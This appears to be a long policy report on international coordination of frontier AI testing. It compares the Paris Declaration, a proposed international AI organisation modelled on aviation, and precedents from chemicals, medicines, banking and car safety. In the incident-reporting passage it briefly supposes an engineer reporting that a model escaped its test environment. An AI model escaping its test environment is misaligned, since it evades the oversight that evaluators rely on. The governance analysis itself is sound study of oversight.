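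| Common methods | Calls on governments to develop and coordinate common standards | Commits signatories to a common evaluation framework, with shared standards and tools |
| International body | Calls on UN members to explore a new institution | Relies on existing networks |

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the statement's text and lists its original signatories: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. Other countries can still sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and noted that the United States,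 China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The request for a new body is cautious. UN members would start from their existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments once a model passed certain capability thresholds. A government can meet the request to "explore" by holding a few meetings. The thresholds would also be technically difficult to apply, because states would need a common test and an agreed score to tell whether a model had crossed one.

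The Call is firmer on testing and asks that evaluators have enough access to assess risks. But it directs its request for "mandatory" tests to companies, which can impose them only on themselves. The signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring the tests.

The country signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The company signatories are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent.

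The declaration covers dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over AI systems. Signatories recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. These are the declaration's most practical promises on testing, because other laboratories could check and reuse the material. The text does not name a host for the repository or set a budget or deadline.

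The wording on developers' duties is weaker than in the Call. The signatories support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets AISI test its models could sign without changing anything, and one that thought a test disproportionate could decline it. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which could become a serious obligation, but only where an authority has done so.

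Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Of the Network's ten members, only the United States and South Korea signed neither, if the European Commission's signature is counted for the EU. Most of the governments that already test models together have therefore given political support to common methods. An important exception is the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Two of those developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, accepted commitments in Paris that the US government did not accept.

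Britain may be able to bring in some of the missing states. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and South Korea.

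## Whether the aviation model can be carried over to AI

When a state regulates aviation badly, all its airlines, including the safe ones, can lose access to foreign markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed putting similar pressure on states that regulate AI badly. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, and certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. The design borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

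### How the International AI Organization would work

The authors assume that the leading AI states will already be regulating developers at home. The international scheme would then have up to five parts:

1. The IAIO would work with national regulators to set minimum standards for how states oversee their AI companies.
2. It would certify each state that had put the standards into law and could enforce them. It would not certify companies.
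3. Certified states would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified states anywhere in their supply chains.
4. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
5. The IAIO could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that failed to enforce them would lose its own certificate.

If a Japanese company built a car's navigation system on a model trained in an uncertified country, other certified states would have to refuse the car, even if Japan were certified.

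As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that states license companies that train large models, models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Certifying states instead of companies helps protect trade secrets. An inspector may need to see a model's algorithms and training methods to examine it closely, and rival governments would like to have that information too. Under the IAIO, American officials would inspect American developers, and the IAIO would check that the officials were doing their job. A small state could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

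Trager, Kreps and Harack wrote in a summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that the IAIO could start with a few major players. It might be a UN agency, a private non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership. Its board could reserve seats for whichever states had the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology.

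According to the paper, the trade bans would probably be legal because trade agreements make exceptions for safety and national security. Judges might still ask how important a ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. It would be hard to show that a ban contributes much if users could easily evade it.

### Why states would enforce the rules

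International penalties usually suffer from free-riding. A government that stops trading with an offender bears the cost itself, while other states share the benefit, so each would rather leave enforcement to others. Making enforcement a condition of certification is meant to reverse that incentive.

For example, suppose a certified state does $1 billion a year in AI trade with an uncertified country and $50 billion with other certified states. Under an ordinary agreement, it gains $1 billion by ignoring the ban. Under the IAIO, it would also risk losing its certificate, and with it the $50 billion. Enforcement would become the default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to act together to change the rules.

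The IAIO would still have to withdraw the certificate, however, and it might hesitate to do that to a powerful member. A member's incentive to stay also depends on which countries are uncertified. If an uncertified country has the best models, trade with it might be worth $50 billion and trade with the certified states only $1 billion, so the member would do better to leave.

Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow, weakening the agreement or ending it. They also expect an agreement with compulsory enforcement to need more political will at the start. The mechanism therefore works better for keeping a large group together than for forming one.

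### Two related designs

Ho and colleagues propose a looser design, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, though Trager and Ho each worked on both papers. It might not monitor compliance at all. Import restrictions are only one possible incentive for states to join, and another is access to AI or computing power.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) takes nuclear power as his main model. He proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them itself. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards.

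| Design | Whom the body checks | Main pressure on states |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | National regulators | Loss of AI trade with certified states |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Possibly states | Several options, including access to AI |
| International AI Agency | Companies and data centres | Loss of access to advanced chips |

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's record to support their approach. By their figures, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better technology explains part of the fall. Even if ICAO deserves much of the credit, its methods would work for AI only if states shared an interest in safety, regulators could measure what they regulate, outsiders could detect violations, and governments could withhold access to large markets.

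### Military value and the common interest in safety

Governments gain little from unsafe airliners, whether their own or another country's. But a powerful AI model may help an army plan attacks or a spy agency break into computers, so a government may worry more about falling behind a rival than about an accident. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness.

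The IAIO would not cover military and intelligence systems, much as the Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft. Private companies were building most of the leading models, and Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for an arms control agreement between governments. They also hoped that experience with civilian monitoring would help with military AI later.

This exemption is much harder to apply to AI because an army and a hospital can use the same model, whereas a fighter jet and an airliner are different machines. The IAIO would exempt AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes. A government could therefore remove a company's most powerful project from the rules by taking it over, and would have most reason to do so when the project had military value.

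Critics also doubt that governments agree on the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites the objection that AI has not prompted a unified response like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. This overstates the contrast, since governments did not set up the IAEA until 1957, 12 years after the bombing. Belfield replied to the objection in 2024, arguing that the key states agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations would provide evidence of how serious the threat was.

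Governments that agree a model is dangerous may still disagree about restraint. The United States and China could both conclude from a test that a model is a powerful cyberweapon, and each could decide that it needs one. Trager and colleagues identify a narrower common interest in keeping such abilities away from smaller actors. That interest is a better basis for common tests of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons than for limits on what the great powers may build.

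### Whether regulators can measure what they regulate

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard. It also calls audits before release "a moving target" because capabilities change so quickly. A score that depends on how many attempts the laboratory allowed would be a weak basis for cutting off a state's trade.

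The IAIO partly avoids this problem by examining governments. Like ICAO's auditors, its staff could check whether a regulator had legal powers, qualified inspectors and a working system of penalties. They could do this before anyone had settled how to test a model. Trager and colleagues would also have the IAIO look at results, as FATF does.

An aviation inspector with proper training and a manual can usually tell whether an aircraft is airworthy, but an AI regulator with excellent staff and procedures might still approve a dangerous model because the test was poor. Certification would still show that the state had a competent agency, but trading partners might take it as proof that the state's models were safe.

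Regulators can use the amount of computing in a training run as a proxy for danger. It is easier to measure and is available before training starts, whereas developers often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. However, any threshold based on it needs constant adjustment. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the IAIO's suggested threshold from the same year.

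Regulators could reasonably move the threshold in either direction. Belfield expects it to rise so that the rules cover only the few largest models. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train could cost $1 million four years later. A threshold that rose with the largest models would miss the cheaper model, while one low enough to include it would cover many more developers.

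Setting the threshold can also reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. The IAIO should tighten its threshold, but if the United States explained why, its rivals would learn that the improvement was possible. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate efficiency from a model's benchmark scores and the computing power used to train it, without seeing the algorithm. They also suggest that a state could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reasons, but admit that this may be less persuasive.

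### Hidden training and internal use

A plane crash is hard to hide, and foreign inspectors can examine an aircraft when it lands, but an AI developer can train a model privately and use it inside the company without ever selling it. Under the IAIO, the developer's own government would be responsible for detecting such a model, and that government might be the project's main customer. Ho and colleagues warn that in high-stakes agreements, such as arms control treaties, fear that others will secretly cheat may keep states from joining.

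Belfield replies that training a frontier model is hard to hide because it requires huge, expensive data centres. If the trends he saw in 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. International rules could then focus on five to ten companies. A registry could track advanced chips with reports from as few as six firms, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

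He also describes a way to check data centres remotely. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips and times the replies. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

These measures would be most useful for finding a large, undeclared data centre. In a declared one, chips might be busy training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a late reply to the puzzle would not show which. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so internal use would be easier to hide. Outsiders would probably need access to company records or staff to detect it.

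Inspectors could get that access, but it might take a long time. The IAEA agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, which Belfield counts as thirteen years after the agency's founding. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

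Aviation offers a useful way to learn about failures. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the comparison most informative for incident reporting, and cites a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reports from legal liability and set up independent investigators. An engineer is more likely to report that a model escaped its test environment if the report cannot be used in a lawsuit. States could adopt such a system without certifying each other or banning trade. But it depends on people being willing to report, so it would do little to uncover a project that a government wanted to hide.

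### Downloadable weights and remote access

An airline that loses its landing rights in a country can no longer fly there, but a ban on an AI model is much easier to evade. If a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. People may also be able to use the model through a foreign online service. Code written with a banned model looks much like any other code, so an import inspector would struggle to find it in a finished product.

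Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. They mention techniques for marking digital files and recording their origin, much as certified timber is tracked from forest to shop. Companies could use such records to prove which models they had used, but a dishonest company could leave a model out.

An import ban can put pressure on a developer even if some people ignore it. Banks, hospitals and car makers would mostly obey it, because they have auditors and a lot to lose. A developer that depended on such customers would want its government to get certified. The ban would have less effect on a developer that gave its models away, and almost none on a criminal who had already downloaded one. A ban is therefore more useful for changing how governments regulate than for keeping a dangerous model out of a country.

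Most countries would also have less leverage in AI than the United States has in aviation. The FAA can put pressure on Mexico because Mexican airlines want American passengers. In AI, most countries buy their strongest models from a few suppliers, so a small state that banned American models would mainly hurt its own companies. The European Union's market might be large enough to make the threat of a ban credible.

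Chip exports give the supplying countries more power. Advanced chips are physical objects, and according to Belfield the key companies that make them are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers can't easily stockpile chips because new generations soon overtake them. But buyers can rent computing power in another country, so Belfield would have cloud companies report large jobs to the authorities. Control over chip exports is probably the strongest means of pressure in any of the three designs, but the United States holds much of that control and could hardly use it against itself.

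China is unlikely to accept such an arrangement willingly. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a largely Chinese group, says that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may undermine the countries that impose them. It calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer restricted countries a way to regain access to chips. Yet he thinks his agency would more likely consist of American allies and exclude China, which would leave one of the two main AI states outside the rules.

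### A network instead of one overseer

In October, Komaitis (2026) proposed a different model in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. He was responding to the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which by then had signatories from more than 30 countries by his count. He supports its demands for independent evaluation and testing before release but has doubts about a new central institution.

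No single organisation runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify connected devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Computer security developed in a similar way. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up an emergency response centre, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, which have shared information since 1990 through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

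Komaitis wants AI institutes in many countries to test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims, using common standards so that others can compare and repeat their work. Accreditation would show which institutes could handle frontier systems securely. He concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, had earlier preferred a network to consolidation because a network could respond to AI's rapid progress.

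A network would probably be better than a central body at finding mistakes. Its members could repeat each other's tests, and a laboratory in Nairobi might notice a failure in Swahili that one in California would miss. The Network's joint exercises found such differences between languages. A network can also start before the United States and China agree on anything, and can continue if one member loses its funding or independence.

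A network of institutes has little power to enforce standards, since AI models, unlike computer networks, can work without common ones. Computer security teams also have a strong reason to share information, because a flaw in one system can be used against many, whereas an AI developer may lose customers by admitting a flaw. If a developer refuses to let an institute test its model, the network of institutes can publicise the refusal but cannot compel access or delay the release.

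A central organisation would not automatically have those powers either. Most international institutions lack the means to constrain states and companies that are powerful in AI, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Komaitis says governments should set rules and hold companies to account. The European Union, for instance, could refuse to let a developer sell a model until an accredited institute had tested it with the network's methods. Companies that want European customers would then have to submit to the tests, though people could still download a model whose developer had published the weights.

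## Small groups of states that set testing methods for the rest of the world

A technical rule can spread around the world even if only a few governments wrote it. The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on illicit money spread this way, and other small groups have spread rules for chemicals, medicines and banks in much the same way. A similar attempt in car safety left the world with two systems.

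| Rules | Who first wrote them | When outsiders got a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data for chemicals (1981) | OECD governments | From 1997, after an inspection |
| Medicine-testing guidelines (from 1990) | Regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the United States | Mostly after a reform in 2015 |
| Basel accord on bank capital (1988) | Central banks and bank supervisors from 12 rich countries | Spain in 2001; China, India, Brazil and others in 2009 |
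| UN vehicle regulations (from 1958) | European governments | Japan joined in 1998; the United States never has |

### Testing a chemical once

A company that sells a new pesticide in several countries may have to repeat its safety tests if each regulator has its own methods. The OECD, which then had 24 members, addressed this in its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). Members must accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the tests followed OECD methods and rules on laboratory practice.

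The OECD's slogan for this is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". A government has to accept the study but can draw its own conclusions from it. It also decides which tests a company must submit. Japan could therefore ban a pesticide that Canada allows, even if both relied on the same rat study.

The system has more than 160 test methods, called Test Guidelines. In Guideline 203, for example, a laboratory keeps fish for 96 hours in water containing the chemical being tested and works out the concentration that kills half of them.

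Regulators introduced rules on good laboratory practice in the 1970s in response to fraudulent data, according to *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology*. In the best-known case, the American firm Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories faked results on drugs and pesticides. Under the OECD's version of the rules, every study needs a written plan, a named director and quality staff who do not work on the study, and the laboratory must keep its raw data. These rules let an inspector check whether the laboratory did what it reported, but they do not make the test scientifically better.

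Each country inspects its own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. Like ICAO, the OECD system mainly checks the government's oversight, but a regulator with good reason to doubt a foreign laboratory can ask the laboratory's home government about it. Countries only have to accept data from evaluated programmes, and only for the products those programmes cover. If a country does not inspect cosmetics laboratories, others can refuse its cosmetics data.

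### The estimate of €309 million a year

The OECD estimates that its chemicals programme saves a net €309 million or so a year. Its *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows how pesticides account for two-thirds of that. Manufacturers reported that testing a new pesticide cost about €21.5 million. The OECD assumed that companies launch 11 a year and sell each one in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. With mutual acceptance of test data, companies pay for one set of tests per pesticide, or €236.5 million a year in total. Without it, the OECD assumed that regulators in the other 2.5 regions would reject 35 per cent of the data, and repeating those tests would cost another €207 million (236.5 × 2.5 × 0.35).

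The saving is proportional to the share of data that regulators would have rejected without the system. Nobody can observe that share, because the system has existed since 1981, so the 35 per cent figure comes from a survey of companies. If the true share were only 15 per cent, the saving on pesticides would fall to €89 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative, since countries would be unlikely to accept so much data from methods other than their own.

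The estimated costs of €8.4 million a year cover the OECD's staff and the time and travel of people attending its meetings, but not the national inspectors or the laboratories' own spending on compliance. The OECD's claim that the savings are more than 35 times the costs is therefore overstated. But the estimate also leaves out the extra sales from getting products to market sooner, which industry sources think could be worth about as much as the savings on tests. The system almost certainly pays for itself, though the exact figure is unreliable. It also spares about 22,800 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

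### How non-members joined

Since 1997 countries outside the OECD have been able to join the data system without joining the organisation. The OECD describes three steps:

1. The country agrees to accept data from the existing participants, who do not yet have to accept its data.
2. It sets up a programme for inspecting its laboratories, while its officials attend OECD meetings and training and observe inspections elsewhere.
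3. Three foreign experts evaluate the programme. If it passes, the OECD can invite the country to become a full participant, and the others must accept its data too.

Seven non-members have completed the process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Thailand was the latest, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Thailand joins OECD agreement on mutual acceptance of chemical safety data* (2020). According to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Continuation of Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) for Singapore GLP Compliance Programme* (2020), Singapore became a full participant in January 2010, and its laboratories can now supply data for markets such as the United States and Europe. This spares Singapore's chemical makers from repeating tests abroad and gives foreign companies a reason to hire its laboratories.

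Full participants formally have the same rights and obligations under the system as OECD members. But only members, the European Commission and OECD staff can propose a new test guideline, according to *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century*. India can influence a draft in meetings, but it would need one of them to propose an Indian method.

China, a major chemical producer, is not a full participant. It has followed the system since 2003 and has discussed entering the first stage. Doing so could conflict with its requirement that companies run certain environmental tests in China, according to JD Supra. China may also find the one-sided terms of that stage hard to accept. ChemLinked's *China Pesticide Registration* reported around 2017 that China would stop unilaterally accepting foreign laboratory data on pesticides. The OECD recognises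 that it could lose influence as chemical production moves to non-member countries.

Britain's medicines regulator offered a partial way around the problem on 4 November 2026, when it said it might consider data from outside the OECD system in some clinical trial applications, for example when patients have advanced cancer and few other options. It will also inspect laboratories that often appear in British applications, according to EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications*. This gives patients and developers more options, but if many regulators did the same, laboratories would again face several sets of inspectors.

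Developing a test guideline often takes more than ten years, so the science in a new one may already be old. Some regulators also still prefer their own versions. *Key Opportunities to Replace, Reduce, and Refine Regulatory Fish Acute Toxicity Tests* gives the US Environmental Protection Agency as an example and notes that these versions can differ markedly in study design. A company that wants smooth US approval may therefore run the American version as well, even though the system was meant to end such duplication.

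### Methods for testing medicines

In 1990 regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States began writing common requirements for new medicines through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH's regulatory members are expected to implement its guidelines, although the guidelines are not laws, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*.

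ICH's founders had expertise and large markets, but they misjudged storage conditions in other countries when they wrote guidelines for stability testing. In these tests, a company stores samples of a medicine at a fixed temperature and humidity, measures how they change, and uses the results to set an expiry date. For years the standard long-term test was at 25°C and 60 per cent humidity, which suited the founders' climates. In 2003 ICH recommended 30°C and 65 per cent for hotter countries. Southeast Asian governments thought this was too dry for their region and chose 75 per cent. ICH withdrew its recommendation in 2006 and left the question to the regions and the World Health Organization.

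ICH published a new stability guideline on 26 November 2026, 19 months after the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). Regulators can now begin to implement it.

China started using ICH's rules years before it could vote on them. In 2010 it issued guidelines based on ICH's common format for drug applications, according to Pink Sheet's *Innovation The Big Winner As China Joins ICH*, and its regulator became a member in June 2017. Brazil and South Korea had joined by then. In June 2018 the members elected China, Singapore and South Korea to the management committee, where the founders already had seats, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018).

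China hoped that ICH membership would bring in foreign medicines faster and make its own industry more competitive, according to FDAnews' *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines*. Slides from an October 2017 workshop, published by the US medicines regulator (FDA, 2017), described the consequence for domestic Chinese companies as "survival of the fittest". Companies whose tests already met the international standard would gain, while weaker ones would lose some of their protection.

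Nigeria and South Africa joined ICH in November 2025, according to RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025). By June 2026 ICH had 25 members, including industry associations, and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). A regulator must already apply at least three core guidelines, on stability, manufacturing and clinical trials, before it can join, according to SBE News (2025). As with chemicals, a country therefore has to adopt rules that others wrote before it gets a full say in new ones.

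### Industry's role in ICH

For ICH's first 25 years, regulators and companies decided on its standards together. An international association of drug makers housed the secretariat and initially paid for it. Critics objected that industry representatives were chairing committees that set regulatory standards, and in 2012 ICH reserved the committee chair for regulators. A 2015 reform gave regulators a clearer lead and opened membership to more countries, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*. ICH also became a legal entity under Swiss law that year (ICH 2021).

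Companies knew how to run the tests and strongly wanted to avoid duplicating them, so their involvement probably helped ICH produce usable rules quickly. *ICH Looks to Global Expansion* (Brennan, 2016) reports that ICH had developed more than 80 guidelines by May 2016. But researchers at universities and hospitals had much less influence than companies did over the rules, which also came to govern their work.

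The guideline on clinical trials caused the most trouble. McMahon, Conway and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* that it was having a disastrous effect on non-commercial trials in Europe, although it was usually not legally binding. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas* found no empirical evidence to support the guideline's widespread adoption, and cited an estimate that monitoring could raise the cost of some trials by 30 to 40 per cent or more.

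Many of these critics run academic trials and have to pay for the monitoring, so they notice its costs more than any fraud or error it prevents. Still, a rule that raises costs this much should have better evidence behind it. ICH conceded part of the criticism in its 2016 and 2025 revisions, which moved towards matching the amount of checking to a trial's risks.

### The Basel accord on bank capital

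The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gave supervisors a common way to measure whether a bank had enough capital to absorb losses. Its members in 1988 were central banks and supervisors from 12 rich countries. Their accord required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Company loans counted in full and home mortgages usually counted at half their value, so a bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

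The Basel Accord had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it. Banks that wanted to borrow or open branches in London and New York needed to look sound to foreign supervisors and investors, and the IMF encouraged governments to use the standard. Spain joined the Basel Committee in 2001, but China, India, Brazil and others joined only in 2009, after a financial crisis that had begun in the founders' markets.

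Applying the accord properly was much harder than adopting it. If a supervisor lets a bank pretend that a bad loan is good, the bank reports capital it does not have. The political scientist Andrew Walter described "mock compliance" of this kind in his study of East Asian countries, *Governing Finance* (2008). The formula also favoured the rich countries of the OECD. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, a year before it needed an IMF rescue, the capital that foreign banks had to hold against long-term loans to Korean banks fell by four-fifths.

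### Two systems for car safety

In 1958, European governments signed a treaty, run by a UN commission, to recognise each other's approvals of vehicles and parts. For example, a national authority tests a sample of a new headlamp and approves the design before the manufacturer can sell it. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation must accept the approval without repeating the test. Countries that join the treaty can choose which regulations to apply.

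In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify under a 1966 vehicle safety law that their own cars meet federal standards. The government later buys some cars, tests them and can order a recall if they fail. American regulators therefore issue no approval that a European authority could recognise, and a European approval does not satisfy American law.

Japan joined the UN agreement in 1998, and other car exporters, including South Korea, followed. Membership let them use one approval in many markets. The United States had much less to gain from switching because its manufacturers already had a huge home market under their own rules. Canada, whose car industry is closely tied to the American one, also relies on self-certification.

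A second agreement, also from 1998, was meant to bring the two sides together. The United States, the EU, Japan and China take part in writing global technical regulations under it. But a country that votes for a regulation only has to begin its own process for adopting it, and can still decide not to. The agreement also lacks the main attraction of the 1958 system, a requirement that countries accept each other's approvals or certificates.

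Some differences go back to old local conditions. American regulators test how well a car protects people who are not wearing seat belts, partly because few Americans wore them when officials developed the rule. European tests assume that people wear them. In 2015 Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared real crashes and found that European cars protected people better in front and side collisions, while American cars did better in rollovers.

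Manufacturers still pay to design and test different versions of the same car. The United States has used trade deals to get other countries to accept some of its cars without modification. South Korea, for example, agreed to admit up to 25,000 cars a year from each American manufacturer under US safety standards, and later doubled the limit. In August 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. If they do, a manufacturer could sell the same car in both markets even though the two governments still test for different things.

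### Conditions for spread

All three groups whose rules spread most widely controlled markets that outsiders wanted to enter. A drug company could hardly ignore the United States, Europe and Japan, and an international bank needed London and New York. But a large market also lets a country stay outside someone else's system, as the United States has done with cars. Market size therefore helps a small group most when its members include all the large markets, or at least when no large market outside the group already has its own rules. ICH was probably wise to admit China before a second set of medicine-testing rules could develop there.

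Common rules save companies money by letting them test a product once, which gives them a reason to lobby for such rules. The incentive is strong for a pesticide that costs €21.5 million to test and weak for a skin-irritation study that costs about €2,200, although even cheap tests add up when a company needs dozens. The Basel accord spread without a comparable saving, mainly because banks and governments wanted to look sound. That motive is enough to get a rule adopted, but it gives a government little reason to apply the rule strictly if outsiders cannot tell the difference.

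Common methods are of little use without trusted laboratories. The OECD made inspection a condition of full participation, so a country could not get its data accepted by only copying the guidelines into its law. The Basel Committee had no similar entry test for the many countries that adopted its accord. The OECD's evaluations are ten years apart, though, which is long enough for a national programme to get worse.

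Test methods are much easier to agree on when the science is settled. Toxicologists can agree on how long to keep fish in a tank for a toxicity test, and chemists can agree on how to measure a drug as it breaks down. Regulators still differ considerably on how to assess newer treatments such as cell and gene therapies. ICH agreed on how to study where gene therapies travel in the body, but its framework for checking that a product stays the same after a manufacturing change fits living cells poorly, according to *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*.

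But rules can also spread without good evidence, as the guideline on clinical trials did. Outsiders adopted it because powerful regulators and companies already used it, and researchers then had to bear the burden of following it. A small group of states with large markets can probably get a weak method adopted almost as easily as a good one. The method is then hard to correct because every country that copied it has built laws, training and inspections around it.

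## Whether a few AI states could set the methods for testing frontier systems

Most developers of the strongest AI models are based in the United States or China. A quick way to get a common testing method would therefore be for those two governments, perhaps with a few others, to agree on one and let everyone else copy it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Only a few states have the models, the access to them and the expertise to write good tests.
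2. Those states could agree on a method.
3. Other states would adopt it.
4. The method would be sound, and people outside the group would accept it.

Whether a few AI states could set the testing methods depends on what they are agreeing to. Two governments might agree on how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task long before either would share its own models' results with the other.

### Who has the models, the access and the expertise

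Few states have the newest models, but any given capability spreads to more states over time. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects models from around the world, including openly available ones, to approach today's frontier. If he is right, a government in Brazil or Kenya will soon be able to download a model as capable as today's best and test it without asking anyone.

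Companies mainly control access to unreleased models. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of them former US government AI officials, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that American developers decide for each release whether to give evaluators access, under non-disclosure agreements. The US government could therefore sign an agreement on testing and still depend on its own companies to carry it out. China may have an advantage. In 2024 Fort noted a draft Chinese standard with specific tests that a generative model must pass before its developer can register it. China's domestic standards work concentrated on subjects such as deepfakes and content control, but a state that already requires developers to take one test can more easily add another.

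More countries have expertise in testing frontier models than develop them. Britain's AI Security Institute writes testing software used around the world, though most of the models it tests belong to American companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes technical research on frontier safety as deeply rooted in the United States and relatively new in China. China, though one of the two essential states, may therefore have less expertise to offer than some states with no leading developer.

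Most governments still have little expertise in testing frontier AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with mostly Chinese contributors, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and on verifying that companies comply. The assessment used only public information, so it would miss a capable testing unit whose work is secret. It still suggests that a small group of countries would have to write the first methods, though the best group would include more than the United States and China.

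### A game with two standards

Whether the two governments could agree depends on what each would gain. A simple game can represent the easiest case, in which both want a common method but each prefers its own because it would suit its laboratories and avoid the cost of rewriting software and retraining staff.

In the table, the first number is the benefit to the United States and the second is the benefit to China. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

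| | China uses the American method | China uses the Chinese method |
|---|---|---|
| **United States uses the American method** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **United States uses the Chinese method** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If China and the United States both use the American method, China gets a payoff of 2. It would get only 1 if it alone went back to the Chinese method, so it stays. For the same reason, the United States would stay in an agreement to use the Chinese method. Neither agreement needs penalties, because neither side gains by breaking it.

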